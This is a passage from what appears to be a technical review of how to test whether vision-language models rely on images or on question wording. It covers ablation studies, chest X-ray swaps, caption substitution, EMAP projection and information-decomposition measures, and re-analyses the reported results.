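| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9 | 27.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 42.0 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 15.9 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 12.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 15.2 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

Without the images, the six open models scored between 1% and 9% across all the question types, so they could answer few of these questions from the text alone. Scores were low even on the original questions, some of which come from AI2D, where Yuan and colleagues found high text-only accuracy. AI2D normally offers answer options, and their absence here might explain part of the difference. The models may also have declined to answer without an image.

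Singla and colleagues read the drop in accuracy from the original to the Vision-Grounded questions as a first sign that models rely on text, but their test without images is evidence against this. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell by 27 points with the image and from 8.7% to 3.9% without it. Losing text-only answers can therefore explain at most about 5 of the 27 points. The rest probably comes from the new questions being harder to answer from the picture, as Singla and colleagues concede could happen. The wording of the original questions might still have helped in combination with the image, for instance by indicating where to look.

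This benchmark also doesn't test counterexamples the way VQA-CE and VLMBias do, because it doesn't specify an expected wrong answer for each question. We therefore can't tell whether a model's errors follow its prior. The benchmark has no human accuracy score either. Reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's proposed answers to the Vision-Grounded questions, compared with 12–22% for the other variants, so these questions are hard even for the model that wrote them.

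The exact scores of the stronger models are also uncertain. Singla and colleagues report overall Vision-Grounded accuracy of 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.0% for Qwen3.5-9B, but their category-level figures imply about 52% and 48%. For the five weakest models, the two sets of figures agree. The claim that open models fall furthest doesn't hold for every open model either, since Qwen3.5-9B has the highest Vision-Grounded score in the table.

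Their training experiment bears on whether failures come from poor vision. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on each question variant, rewarding correct, properly formatted answers and keeping the image encoder fixed. Accuracy rose from 21.5% to 39.3% on 100 held-out Vision-Grounded questions. On 200 questions from other sources, 40 of them from ViLP, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%, depending on the training variant. If these gains reflect better answers and not just better formatting, the encoder must already have supplied visual information that the language model had failed to use.

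## Image ablation, where visual evidence is blurred, masked or swapped

In image ablation, the experimenter removes or alters part of an image and asks the model the same question it answered about the original. If the answer stays the same after the visual evidence for it is removed, the answer did not depend on that evidence in that case. The rest of the image, the wording of the question, or both were enough to produce it.

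A model that keeps its answer when the visual evidence is masked may still have used that evidence when it was visible. If a black box covers a yellow banana, a model that falls back on "yellow" only when the colour is hidden gives the same answer as one that always says "yellow". Removing the whole image has the same limitation. Replacing the banana with a green one distinguishes the two models, because only the first should change its answer to "green".

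The common forms of ablation differ in what they leave for the model to use.

| Change to the input | Example | What could still produce the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole image | Send the question with a black picture | The wording |
| Degrade the image | Blur it, add noise or delete image tokens | The wording and anything still recognisable |
| Hide the relevant region | Put a black box over the banana | The wording and the rest of the picture |
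| Swap in other visual evidence | Replace the banana, or the whole photograph | The wording and anything the two pictures share |
| Replace the image with a caption | Describe the photograph in a paragraph | The wording and whatever the caption mentions |

### The Visual Sensitivity Index

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurs only the part of the image that the question is about. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) then measures how far the model's prediction of the next token has moved:

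VSI = KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / p′(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability of token v with the intact image, p′(v) is its probability with the blurred image, and the sum runs over the most probable tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. To find the region, a program extracts the main noun phrase from the question, an object detector draws a box around the matching object, and a segmentation model narrows the box to the object's outline.

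Zhang tested six open VLMs from the LLaVA, Qwen and Idefics families on three benchmarks. POPE asks whether a named object is in the picture, MMVP asks about basic visual properties, and HallusionBench includes many charts and diagrams. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of samples had a VSI below 0.05, which Zhang classes as insensitive.

Answer probabilities can still shift noticeably at a VSI of 0.05. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the intact image and 78% with the blurred one, and "no" the rest, the VSI is about 0.05 (with natural logarithms). A fall from 55% to 45% gives a VSI of only 0.02, although it changes the answer. The threshold therefore selects samples where blurring had little effect on the probabilities, including a few where the answer changed because "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely.

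Zhang compared blurring the relevant region with blurring the whole image for Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples. With the relevant region blurred, the median VSI was 0.09 and 41.5% of samples fell below 0.05. With the whole image blurred, the median was 2.78 and only 6% fell below 0.05. The model responds to the image on nearly every question but is often insensitive to the particular region that Zhang's program selected.

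On POPE, much of that insensitivity could be correct behavior. About half of POPE's questions ask about an object that isn't in the picture. If there is no spoon, blurring any one region should leave the answer at "no". The detector found no box in fewer than 3% of POPE and MMVP samples, so it must have drawn boxes around something else for most of the absent objects. In Zhang's figures, which combine questions about present and absent objects, 42% of POPE samples fall below the threshold across the six models, and correct answers about absent objects could account for a large part of that.

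The models also tend to be insensitive on the same samples. The rank correlation of their VSI scores averages 0.40 over all pairs of models, and 0.55 on POPE. Zhang attributes this to similar pretraining of their image encoders. It could also come from the samples themselves, since all six models got the same questions with the same regions blurred. If a region is tiny, misses the object or is assigned to an object that isn't in the image, blurring it should have little effect on any of the models.

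A low VSI does not reliably indicate a wrong answer. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of answers wrong in the fifth of samples with the lowest VSI and none wrong in the highest fifth. On MMVP the order reversed, with 15% errors in the lowest fifth and 25% in the highest. VSI predicted errors best for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice science questions, where a random wrong answer had a lower VSI than a random right one 87% of the time. That figure comes from 46 questions, with the whole image blurred.

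### What the encoder probe detects

A low VSI could mean that the blur was too slight to show up in the image encoder's output. To test this, Zhang used the 83 of 200 samples on which Qwen3-VL-8B had a VSI below 0.05. For each of the six models, Zhang trained a linear probe on the image encoder's output to distinguish blurred images from intact ones. Both versions of each image were kept together in either the training or the test data. The high-VSI column gives the probe's accuracy on a comparison set of sensitive samples.

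| Model | Probe, low-VSI samples (%) | Probe, high-VSI samples (%) | Top answer changed, low-VSI samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 89.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 88.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1 | 88.9 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2 | 85.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9 | 90.6 | 10.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3 | 87.6 | 8.4 |

The probes detected the blur 72–79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed in only two to nine of the 83 samples (2–11%). Zhang concludes that the encoders carry the information but the language models fail to use it.

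The probe only had to detect blur, so its results show that information about the blur reached the encoders' output, but not that the output contained the answer to the question. A dog may still be recognisable in a blurred image, so a model that still answers "dog" may be using its encoder's output.

Zhang also subtracts the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71. This overstates the disconnect, because a probe that guesses scores 50%, which would produce a gap of 0.50 if the model never changed its answer. The probes were less accurate on the insensitive samples than on the sensitive ones, which suggests that the blur had altered the insensitive images less. Weak blur may therefore partly, but not fully, explain why the model's answers didn't change.

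On 11 of Zhang's samples, three of the models gave the same kind of confident wrong answer, such as saying a clearly visible object was absent, and blurring the relevant region barely changed their predictions. More cases like these, counted separately from correct answers about absent objects, would be better evidence for the disconnect than the overall percentages.

### Deleted tokens, black boxes and replaced objects

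In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems even more damaging. They deleted a random share of the image tokens, the vectors that represent patches of the picture, before the language model received them. With 75% of the tokens gone, the POPE accuracy of two models fell by only about three points. Two other models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with all of them present.

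But random deletion rarely removes an object completely. LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture with 576 tokens. If three quarters of them are deleted, an object that covers just ten tokens loses all ten with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. As Lan and colleagues note, the encoder has also mixed information between patches before the deletion, so a background token may carry information about the object. The experiment shows that the tokens are redundant and that POPE's questions can be answered with little visual detail.

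With the top half and bottom-left quarter of each picture blacked out, the seven models tested still scored 76–81% on POPE, compared with 94–98% on the intact pictures. With the whole picture black, six of them scored 50–51% and the seventh scored 57%. Scores of 50% came mostly from answering "no" every time, which is correct whenever the object is absent. So the accuracy with three quarters of the picture hidden includes many correct answers that required no visual evidence.

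The more informative tests used only questions about objects that were present. Lan and colleagues blackened the object's pixels in the first test and the whole box around it in the second. In the third, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer became "no". The table gives the share of "yes" answers on POPE.

| Model | Original (%) | Object blackened (%) | Box blackened (%) | Object replaced (%) |
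|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Molmo-7B | 94 | 67 | 46 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Blackening an object's pixels leaves a silhouette, and a black shape with two pointed ears and a tail is still good evidence of a cat. The box hides the outline, and every model answered "yes" less often when it was used. But the box doesn't show that the object is absent. If it covers something in a baseball player's hand, "yes" is a sensible answer to a question about a glove.

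Replacing the object, instead of covering it with a box, means a model can no longer infer that it is still there but hidden. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" most often with the box, at 84%, but only 34% of the time when another object was there instead. Its answers with the box seem to have come largely from inference about what was behind it. LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 71% to 63%, so it still answered "yes" in most cases when the object was no longer in the picture. If Lan and colleagues had used only the box, LLaVA-1.5 would have looked better grounded than Qwen3-VL-8B.

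Rates of 27–63% are still far above the correct rate of zero. The wording alone probably doesn't explain these errors, since most of the models said "no" when the whole picture was black. A multimodal shortcut explains them better, in which the words "baseball glove" and a visible baseball field together lead to "yes". Lan and colleagues also attribute the errors to the surrounding scene.

Counting unchanged answers also misses weaker effects. Lan and colleagues computed a margin for each question,

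Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

On questions about objects that were present, its average fell from 4.56 with the original picture to 2.20 with the object's pixels blackened, and to 1.05 with the object replaced. The first drop reduced the odds in favour of "yes" from about 96 to 1 to 9 to 1. The answer was still "yes", but the object's pixels had clearly contributed to it. A model that moved between these odds would have a VSI of about 0.07, so Zhang's index would classify it as sensitive, but a test of the final answer would not.

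### Swapping chest X-rays

Altering one object in a photograph may leave traces of the editing. In medicine, researchers can often avoid editing because large archives contain thousands of real images with the same finding and thousands without it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) used such archives to test five open VLMs. It compared them with a vision-only classifier based on the RAD-DINO image encoder and two language models that received only the question.

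Their swap tests use 1,852 questions of the form "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" In the opposite-label swap, they replaced the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite pneumonia label, so the right answer changed. In the same-label swap, the new patient had the same label, so the right answer stayed the same. The same-label swap is the control, which measures how often a model changes its answer merely because the picture is different.

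They also ran an occlusion test on 452 cases, each an X-ray with one box that marks the finding for radiologists, so an X-ray with several boxes counts as several cases. They blacked out the box and, as a control, a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position in the chest. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

| System | Same-label swap (%) | Opposite-label swap (%) | Marked region black (%) | Equal region black (%) |
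|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (no text) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, answered "yes" to every question. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a converted version that they had not checked against the original, so the conversion may have caused this. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the image was swapped for one with the same label as when the new image had a different label. It evidently reacts to the image, but its changes don't follow the finding. Without the same-label control, its 15% rate of changed answers might have been mistaken for weak use of the evidence. It said "yes" in too few of the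 452 cases for a useful occlusion result.

The other three VLMs changed far more answers when the label changed, so they do use the X-ray. But they kept about half of their correct answers when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray. The RAD-DINO classifier receives no text and still kept 40%, so this can happen without any influence from wording. The classifier may have learned how common each finding is, since it has a separate output for each, but poor reading of the X-rays is the simpler explanation. Subtracting the same-label changes from the opposite-label changes gives a system's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one on the replacement X-rays. For the three VLMs, the average of sensitivity and specificity is therefore about 61–65%, compared with 50% for a constant answer.

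The results also vary by radiological finding. In the opposite-label swap, the three VLMs and the RAD-DINO classifier changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of these four systems changed only 2–6%. A single overall figure for a model's use of images would hide this difference. The systems fell into the same categories on 1,380 questions from another hospital's archive.

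### Context and badly placed boxes

The occlusion test alone would understate how much the RAD-DINO classifier uses the image. Hiding the marked region changed only 6% of its correct answers, the smallest share among the systems that use the image at all, but the classifier has no other input and followed the label best in the swaps. It must get its evidence from elsewhere in the X-ray, perhaps from other signs of the same disease or from a tube that doctors fit to patients who have it.

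Radiologists also keep most of their correct answers when part of the image is masked. Lotfinia and colleagues showed two radiologists 100 of the 452 cases with and without the black box, and told them to judge from the rest of the image if the box covered what they needed. One changed 38% of their correct answers and the other 13%. The three VLMs that use the image fell between them, changing 21–28% on the same cases. An unchanged answer under a mask is therefore weak evidence of a text shortcut unless we know how people answer the same masked image, and few ablation studies include that comparison.

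Even the radiologists' boxes were often inaccurate. Two radiologists rated 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. When the analysis kept only boxes that one of the radiologists had rated accurate, that radiologist's share of changed answers rose from 38% to 62% and the other's from 13% to 24%. Many findings also had several boxes, and the test covered only one at a time. For findings with a single box, the share of changed answers rose from 30% to 38% for Gemma-4-26B but fell from 18% to 13% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

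An automatic detector is likely to make more mistakes than a radiologist. On HallusionBench, Zhang's detector found no region in about 19% of samples, so the program blurred the whole image. Blurring everything raises the VSI and hides some insensitivity, while a box around the wrong object lowers the VSI. Lan and colleagues discarded samples where detection or segmentation had failed, and checked the replaced objects by hand. That left only 117 samples for the replacement test, but the object in question was probably gone from those images.

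### Unfamiliar images and default answers

Ablated images are unlike the ones that models receive in training. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that some changes of answer may therefore reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of evidence. In their tests, they replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that use the image said "no" whenever they gave an answer. Gemma-4-26B mostly refused to answer about the cat, on the grounds that there was no chest in the picture.

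The models kept 25–41% of their correct answers under these conditions because the right answer to those questions was "no". They would have kept more in a dataset with more negative cases. The figure depends on the models' default answer and the mix of questions, and does not measure how the models treat a real X-ray.

The default can also vary with the kind of damage. When Lan and colleagues allowed "unknown" as an answer on POPE, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for about 80% of pictures that were three-quarters noise, but never for an all-black picture, which contains even less information.

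The best control for occlusion in these studies is a second black rectangle placed elsewhere in the image. Any change it causes must come from the strange shape or from what it covers, so the extra changes from masking the marked region are better evidence that the region matters. The control's position also matters. Gemma-4-26B changed only 3% of its answers when the rectangle was in a far corner, compared with 10% at the matched position. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the extra effect of masking the marked region shrank to 4 percentage points with the matched control (95% interval 0.3 to 8.0).

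Zhang has no comparable test that blurs a region elsewhere in the image by the same amount, so some of the large shift in the whole-image result may come from the blur being unusual. This is less of a concern for the low VSI scores, because a disturbance from the strange image would normally raise them. Varying the blur strength between 10 and 40 left the ranking of samples much the same, but this doesn't settle the issue because all of those images are unusual too.

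Swapping in a real X-ray largely avoids the objection, since the model receives the kind of image it was built for. But the new patient differs from the original in many ways besides the finding. The same-label swap estimates the average effect of those differences. Lotfinia and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only questions where the original and both replacement X-rays had been taken from the same direction, and every system stayed in its category. Devices and accompanying diseases could still reveal the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest using X-rays edited to remove only the finding, which would be closer to Lan and colleagues' replaced objects, but the editing would have to leave no traces the model could use.

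### Replacing the image with a caption

A caption avoids strange images altogether, because text is what the language model inside a VLM handles best. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, tested eight open VLMs on nine benchmarks with the image, with a caption in its place, and with no useful image. One model, InternVL3-14B, wrote the captions for all of them. The measure they call Caption Substitution is the share of accuracy lost with the caption:

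(accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image

Despite the measure's name, a high value means the caption is a poor substitute for the image. In about a third of the model-benchmark pairings, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that models barely need the image for many benchmarks.

Similar accuracy with captions and images doesn't show that a model can answer without visual evidence. On CountBench, which asks how many of something are in a picture, models did about as well with captions as with images, but their average accuracy was 78.6% with the image and 9.5% with the question alone. The answers depended heavily on visual evidence, which the captions supplied in words. On MMMU, the models averaged 46.5% with the image and 42.7% without it, which is direct evidence that they can earn much of their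 score without the image.

Captions can also introduce errors. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a small, partly hidden yellow cube. The caption describes the object as looking cylindrical or rounded, and the VLM answers "a cylinder", although it had answered correctly from the image. The writer of a caption usually doesn't know the question, so the caption may also leave out the detail needed to answer it. Lower accuracy with captions therefore doesn't prove that the question requires information that words can't express.

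The MMMU results are the most interesting. Fu and colleagues report each model's accuracy with the image and the two relative losses, which together give the other accuracies.

| Model | With image (%) | With caption (%) | Question alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 27.3 | 39.6 | 35.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.6 | 57.9 | 49.7 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 45.3 | 57.2 | 47.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 57.4 | 53.1 | 49.0 |
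| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.2 | 53.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

All three InternVL3.5 models did worse with the image than without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that these models recall MMMU answers from pretraining and that the image interferes. Recall can't be the full explanation, because the captions raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points above the question alone, which shows that the models could use information about the picture when it was given as text.

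This may be a failure to connect vision with what the language model can do, as Fu and colleagues also propose. But InternVL3-14B, which wrote the captions, scored higher on MMMU with images than any of the InternVL3.5 models, so its captions may contain details that the InternVL3.5 encoders missed. To separate these explanations, one could have each InternVL3.5 model caption the picture and then answer from its own caption.

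Not every model did better with text. The Qwen models did better with the image than with the caption, as did LLaVA-1.5 in Kim and colleagues' experiment with written descriptions of photographs. Fu and colleagues also report that larger models depend less on images, but the average share of accuracy that needed the image fell only from 73–74% in the smallest models to 68–70% in the largest. Those averages include benchmarks on which the models got fewer than one question in ten right, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

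## Measuring whether image and text interact in the answer

If swapping the image changes a model's answer, the model has used the image. But it may have only added scores computed from the image alone to scores computed from the question alone. To test for cross-modal interaction, we have to check whether such a sum could have produced the same answers.

### What unimodal baselines leave open

The usual evidence that a model combines its inputs is that it beats both a text-only and an image-only version. This shows that each input adds something the other lacks. But a plain sum can beat both versions too:

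f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, report results on about 4,000 tweets labelled by sentiment. A linear model classified 67.2% of them correctly from the image alone, 73.1% from the text alone and 76.1% from both. A linear model can't represent interactions between image and text, so the gain from using both must have come from adding their separate contributions.

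Researchers often also compare such a sum with a more flexible model. On the same tweets, a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, which can multiply text features by image features, reached 80.9%, 4.8 points more than the sum. The gain may not come from interaction between text and image, because the kernel also multiplies text features by each other and image features by each other, so it may get more out of each input separately.

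### Projecting a model onto a sum

Hessel and Lee remove the interactions between image and text from one trained model instead of comparing two different models. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), finds the sum of an image-only term and a text-only term that comes closest to the model's own scores.

Take N examples, each with a text and an image, and run the model on all N² combinations, most of which pair a text with the image from another example. Write fᵢⱼ for the score of text i with image j. The aim is to choose a number τᵢ for each text and φⱼ for each image that minimise

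Σᵢⱼ (fᵢⱼ − τᵢ − φⱼ)²

Setting the derivative with respect to τᵢ to zero shows that τᵢ is the average score of text i over all images, minus the average of the φs. In the same way, φⱼ is the average score of image j over all texts, minus the average of the τs. Averaging the first result over all texts shows that the two subtracted averages add up to the grand mean, which is the average of all N² scores. The projected score is therefore

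τᵢ + φⱼ = (mean for text i) + (mean for image j) − (grand mean)

One equation in the paper has a plus sign before the last term, but the paper's algorithm and proof use a minus sign. With several candidate answers, the same calculation applies to each answer's scores separately.

Suppose a test has two yes/no questions, t₁ and t₂, with their images v₁ and v₂, and a positive score means "yes".

| | v₁ | v₂ | Mean for the text |
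|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| t₂ | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean for the image | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 (grand mean) |

For t₁ with v₁, the projected score is 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. The other three follow in the same way.

| Pair | Original score | Projected score | Answer after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ with v₁ | 4 | 2.5 | yes, as before |
| t₁ with v₂ | 2 | 3.5 | yes, as before |
| t₂ with v₁ | −3 | −1.5 | no, as before |
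| t₂ with v₂ | 1 | −0.5 | no, previously yes |

Only the first and last pairs are real examples. If the right answer to both is "yes", the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because its answer for t₂ with v₂ depended on the interaction. With a plus sign instead of the minus, all four scores would have been positive.

The projection moved every score by 1.5, a quarter of f₁₁ − f₁₂ − f₂₁ + f₂₂, the combination used earlier to show that the tennis rule was not a sum. The interaction was equally large in all four cells, but removing it changed the answer only where the original score was close to zero. Accuracy can therefore stay high after the projection even if the model's scores contain a sizeable interaction.

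### What EMAP found on VQA and elsewhere

Hessel and Lee first tried the method on artificial data in which the label depended on whether two vectors, one for each input, had a positive dot product. A model that only adds together a separate score for each input cannot solve this task. A small neural network scored 99.0% before projection and 53.8% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

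They then fine-tuned LXMERT on VQA v2 and GQA, and averaged the results over 15 random samples of 500 questions.

| Dataset | LXMERT (%) | After projection (%) | Always the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

LXMERT loses about 30 points on VQA v2 when its scores have to be a sum of an image term and a text term. This is strong evidence for interaction, because those points can't come from adding a language prior to a general impression of the picture. The remaining accuracy is close to that of a text-only LSTM, which Hessel and Lee report as 44.3% on VQA v2 and 41.1% on GQA.

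An example with two questions shows why a sum does so badly. One photograph shows a dog and no cat, another shows a cat and no dog, and we ask whether each animal is in each photograph. The correct answers for the first photograph are "yes" to the dog and "no" to the cat, and the reverse for the second. In a sum, the two scores that should be positive always have the same total as the two that should be negative, so at least one answer must be wrong. VQA v2 contains many such questions because the same photograph often has several questions with different answers.

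The results were quite different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced to require both inputs. The table shows how Hessel and Lee's best interactive model scored on each task before and after projection. All scores are percentages, but the tasks use different metrics.

| Task | Image only | Text only | Linear sum | Best interactive model | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, author's intent | 73.6 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
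| Instagram, semiotic relation | 56.5 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram, contextual relation | 61.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, how image and text relate | 47.2 | 37.6 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, popularity | 59.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment (603 tweets) | 73.3 | 69.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter sentiment (about 4,000 tweets) | 67.2 | 73.1 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

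In the last row, the projected version of the support vector machine still beats the linear sum by 4.6 points, so nearly all of the support vector machine's advantage came from better use of each input on its own. On six of the seven tasks, the model and its projection gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. The exception is the Twitter task of judging whether the image adds meaning and whether it shows what the text mentions. Projection lowered performance by 2.4 points there, as expected if the label describes the relation between image and text.

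The other six tasks may still require interaction. Hessel and Lee point out that models may need more data to learn interactions, and five of these six datasets have about 4,000 examples or fewer. The models may also process each input too poorly for combining them to help. An EMAP result applies to a particular trained model and test set, and a better model might gain a lot from interaction on the same task.

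### What the projection takes for granted

Many of the N² combinations make no sense, such as a question about a banana paired with a picture of a tennis match. With 500 examples, only 500 of the 250,000 combinations are real. The projection is the sum closest to the model's scores on all the combinations, counting each equally, so it need not be the sum with the best accuracy on the real pairs. A model trained as a sum from the start might do better than 40.5% on VQA v2.

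The projected score also depends on the mix of examples. The tennis rule scores 1 only if its conditions on the question and the image both hold. If half of the questions and half of the images meet their condition, the projected score is 0.75 when both conditions hold and at most 0.25 otherwise, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same answers as the rule itself. But if only a tenth of each meet their condition, the same rule has a projected score of 0.19 when both hold, and the same cut-off never gives "tennis".

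Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. For each colour, the best of the three banana models in the first section multiplied a probability based on the image by one based on how common the colour was. The logarithm of this product is the sum of an image part and a text part. EMAP uses the scores before they are converted to probabilities. These scores are usually on a logarithmic scale, so EMAP would find no interaction in this model, while a method that used the probabilities would find one.

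The method suits classifiers with a fixed list of answers, because an answer such as "yellow" means the same thing for every question. It is harder to apply to multiple-choice tests for current VLMs. If the options are lettered, "B" may mean "pneumonia" in one question and "four" in the next, so an image's average score for "B" over all questions means very little. Any model that uses the image at all would then almost inevitably show a large drop after projection.

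### Four kinds of information

Partial information decomposition (PID) starts from mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. With V for the image, T for the text and Y for the answer, it divides the information that both inputs give about the answer into four parts:

I(V, T; Y) = R + U_V + U_T + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides. U_V is unique to the image and U_T to the text. S is synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. For each input alone,

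I(V; Y) = R + U_V

I(T; Y) = R + U_T

In the dog and cat example, each question and each photograph is equally likely. Given only the question or only the photograph, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but the two together determine the answer. The one bit of information they provide about the answer is therefore entirely synergistic.

In general there are three equations and four unknowns, so a further definition is necessary. The one that most of the VLM studies use considers every imaginary joint distribution Q of image, text and answer that keeps the relation between each input and the answer as it is in the real distribution P. Only the way the two inputs go together may change. Synergy is the information that disappears in the least informative of these distributions:

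S = I_P(V, T; Y) − min_Q I_Q(V, T; Y)

The other three terms then follow from the equations above. For the tennis rule, with each condition independently true half the time, the two inputs together give 0.81 bits about the answer and each alone gives 0.31. In the least informative rearrangement, the conditions are always both true or both false, so knowing both adds nothing to knowing one. The two inputs together then give only 0.31 bits, all of it redundant, and the other 0.5 bits, about 62% of the original total, is synergy. Under the same proportions, EMAP did not change any of the rule's answers. Both calculations are right, but the amount of interaction depends on the measure chosen.

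### Estimating the terms in large models

The definition requires a distribution over every possible image and text, which nobody has. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, approximate it for multiple-choice and yes/no questions as follows:

1. Average the vectors that represent the image into one vector, and do the same for the text.
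2. Record the model's probabilities for the answer options with both inputs, then with the text vectors replaced by random noise, and then with the image vectors replaced by noise. The noise has the same mean and spread as the real vectors.
3. If the model gives the listed options too low a total score, treat its answer as an even spread over them.
4. Train small neural networks to find the least informative distribution Q that meets the constraints, and calculate the four terms from it.

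The correct answers play no part in this. The terms describe what determines the model's choice, whether or not the choice is right.

Xiu and colleagues analysed 26 open VLMs on POPE and three other benchmarks. MMBench tests general visual reasoning, Reefknot asks about relations between objects, and PMC-VQA contains medical questions. Redundant and image-unique information were both small throughout, so nearly all the differences were in synergy and text-unique information.

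There is a simple reason to expect this. Without the question "Is there a spoon?", no picture can tell a model whether to answer "yes". Without the options, it can't indicate a letter either. In an example from Reefknot, all four of the models shown gave each option 25% from the image alone. If I(V; Y) is close to zero, then R and U_V must be close to zero as well, and

S ≈ I(V; Y | T)

On such benchmarks, synergy is therefore nearly equal to the information the image adds once the question is known. Ahmed and colleagues used the corresponding quantity for correct answers to explain why training can produce models that ignore the image. But synergy here includes any use of the image, however crude, so a high value does not show that the model has combined the inputs in a richer way.

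### Differences between tasks and models

Synergy made up a larger share of the information on MMBench and POPE than on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where the text-unique share was higher. Xiu and colleagues call MMBench and POPE synergy-driven and the other two knowledge-driven. The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
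|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The last column is reassuring about the estimator, since models with more synergy should lose more performance without the image. It is weaker as independent evidence, because synergy and this performance loss measure nearly the same thing on these tests.

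Part of the correlation with accuracy may come from how well models follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the first word is the right option letter. A model that writes a sentence instead gets no credit, and it may also give the letters so little probability that step 3 turns its answer into a uniform distribution, which contains no information. Its accuracy and synergy would then both be low for a reason unrelated to vision.

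The term "knowledge-driven" is also too strong. On PMC-VQA, Gemma3-4B had 1.86 bits of text-unique information, out of a maximum of 2 for a question with four options. The wording thus determined almost all of its choices, but the measure can't distinguish medical knowledge from a harmful language prior. Even on the two knowledge-driven benchmarks, accuracy correlated at least as strongly with synergy as with text-unique information.

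The differences between model families were fairly stable. InternVL and Qwen models tended to have high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.11 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 bits for Gemma3-4B. These differences are between family medians and don't hold for every model. On PMC-VQA, for example, Cambrian-34B had less text-unique information (0.70 bits) than Qwen2.5-VL-72B (0.89 bits).

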